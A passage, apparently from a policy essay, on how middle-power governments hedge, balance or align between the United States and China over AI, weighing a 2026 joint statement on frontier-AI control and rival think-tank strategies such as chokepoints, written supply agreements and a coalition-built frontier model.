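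Countries don't always fit into one row of the table. Joining Pax Silica counts as bandwagoning if the United States is the would-be hegemon, but as balancing if China is. A government might also join only for the factories and investment. The table is therefore a better guide to what governments did than to why they did it.

Kazakhstan can hedge because both powers want what it has, namely minerals for AI hardware and cheap electricity for data centres. In 2026 it signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion that involves Nvidia, and local officials say Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. The research lab AidData has also found official Chinese grants and loans for projects that use or enable AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. This money could serve as side payments, but it also helps Chinese companies find customers.

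The United States has started to object to countries hedging between it and China. Its State Department said that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while they engage substantively in initiatives with a competing vision. This condition resembles the exclusive contracts in models of divide and rule, with governments in place of customers. Kazakhstan will have to give up one set of benefits if Washington enforces the rule. Otherwise, other countries will learn that they can join both. Indonesia has joined the Chinese organisation and wants to take part in both blocs, and Singapore is considering joining China's.

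### Signing a statement and paying for it

On 21 September 2026 a group of governments led by Norway and Finland published a joint statement. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the Finnish president's website, lists leaders or ministers from 20 states, plus the president of the European Commission. The states include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. France, Britain, Japan, South Korea and India were not on the list at that point, but others could still endorse the statement.

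The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an international institution that could verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Such an institution might give AI holders a line that they all recognise, as in Weingast's model, although the signatories propose no specific threshold.

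Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the statement as "just a call to action", but also as a promising sign of coordination. The statement makes it common knowledge that 20 governments share a concern. But it gives almost no evidence of who would resist a would-be hegemon, since it names neither the United States nor China and commits no signatory to spend money or give anything up. The signatories include Kazakhstan, which belonged to both blocs, and the United Arab Emirates, which relied on American technology. As with the companies' open-weight letter in July, signing required so little that even a government planning to free ride could have done it.

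There is a similar gap between what governments say about AI and what they legally require. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules on risk assessment, testing, prohibited uses and incident reporting as they stood on 30 July 2026. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of all the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required developers to have their models evaluated. These rules concern safety rather than resistance to a hegemon, but they suggest that governments find it much easier to agree on which subjects to address than to impose duties on a powerful foreign company.

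The planned European computing centres are a more expensive commitment. They would host up to 100,000 advanced chips, according to ECFR, whereas Anthropic alone has agreed to use up to a million of Google's chips. Both this plan and the research initiative that France and Germany announced in November 2025 predate the June order, so they cannot be responses to it. Neither requires a government to give up American models.

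### Rival advice to middle powers

Middle powers have received conflicting advice about how to reduce their dependence, partly because their advisers expect different things from AI. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes four scenarios: "Chokepoint World", "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage". The scenarios differ in how fast the best systems improve and in the "frontier premium", meaning how far those systems stay ahead of cheap or open alternatives.

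In the Chokepoint World scenario, progress is fast and the frontier premium is large, so the United States has the motive and the means to restrict access. Winter-Levy and his colleagues advise middle powers to control something the AI supply chain cannot do without, such as ASML's chipmaking machines. They think this would help in almost every scenario and would help most in the dangerous ones. But few countries have such a chokepoint, and it is hard to predict which new chokepoints will matter. A country can also lose one through a sale. Chatham House cites DeepMind, the British AI company that Google bought in 2014 for more than $500 million.

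Forethought proposes that middle powers bargain for American AI with China as the fallback. They could also host data centres for American developers, buy shares in them and use their models widely, so that a cut-off would cost the developers more. But a country that doubles its use of a supplier's models roughly doubles what both sides would lose in a cut-off, and the smaller side usually had more to lose already, as in Bulgaria's case. The threat to turn to China is also hard to believe when it comes from a country that American forces defend. Forethought concedes that selling chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States is far outside what governments would consider today. If they did, they might strengthen a second would-be hegemon, much as Pergamum strengthened Rome.

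A country can also align itself with one power, an option included in Chatham House's analysis. The United Arab Emirates used its capital and energy to get good terms from the United States. An aligned country avoids the expense of developing its own technology, but it depends on its partner remaining willing to supply it. The order of 12 June came ten days after Anthropic widened access for organisations in friendly countries, so friendship alone is a weak guarantee. Chatham House recommends written agreements that specify when the supplier may suspend access, but a middle power may have no way to enforce them.

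Pooling resources would reduce dependence on the United States and China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) holds that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep a meaningful choice. ECFR wants its proposed club to fund research into alternatives to today's methods, which might make frontier AI cheaper. Leicht objects that such research would produce results only after the United States had deployed superintelligence. ECFR also suggests that Europe open its computing centres to partners such as Britain and Canada in return for money and access to theirs. But members would have to trust one another, and EU countries still depend overwhelmingly on American companies for cloud services and frontier models.

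Leicht proposes that a coalition build a frontier model with methods already known to work. He thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders, and would let Britain, Japan and South Korea join later. He leaves open whether readers should take this as a plan or as proof that the idea is hopeless. Even well-funded companies have struggled to keep up, and he notes that xAI now rents computing power to Anthropic. Forethought advises against trying, because it doubts that middle powers could catch up.

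The coalition would also be easy to divide. Leicht asks whether Britain, for example, would refuse large data-centre investments and an exemption from export controls if the United States offered them in return for leaving. He proposes requiring members to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, so that they cannot easily withdraw them. These commitments would work like the deposits in the earlier example of ten holders, but governments would have to hand over the money before they knew whether the model would be any good.

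Some preparations would help under any of these strategies. Chatham House suggests that governments set money aside for an emergency, negotiate with a replacement supplier in advance and require suppliers' systems to work together. Each government would benefit from its own backup whatever the others did, so it would have less reason to free ride. If many governments had backups, a would-be hegemon's threats would also deter fewer of them.

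### Two rival powers are not one hegemon

Most of this behaviour depends on having two powers to choose between. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran 2026) examines how South Korea, Singapore and India delay commitments, align selectively and mediate between the American and Chinese camps. Countries like these gain influence partly because neither great power can easily verify the other's claims about AI. If one power won outright, there would be no rivals to mediate between and no second supplier to hedge with, so Kazakhstan would have to resist or submit.

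Governments that now hedge might join a coalition once they had no safer option, or they might decide that resistance had become hopeless, as Wohlforth's theory of very strong leaders predicts. We cannot tell which from how they behave towards two rivals.

The record is also too short to rule out balancing. Data centres and joint research programmes take years to plan and build, so a lack of results four months after the June order is weak evidence of what governments will eventually do. The order lasted only eighteen days and made no demands on foreign governments. Leicht thinks that "another Fable episode or two" might persuade countries to join a coalition they would refuse to join today.
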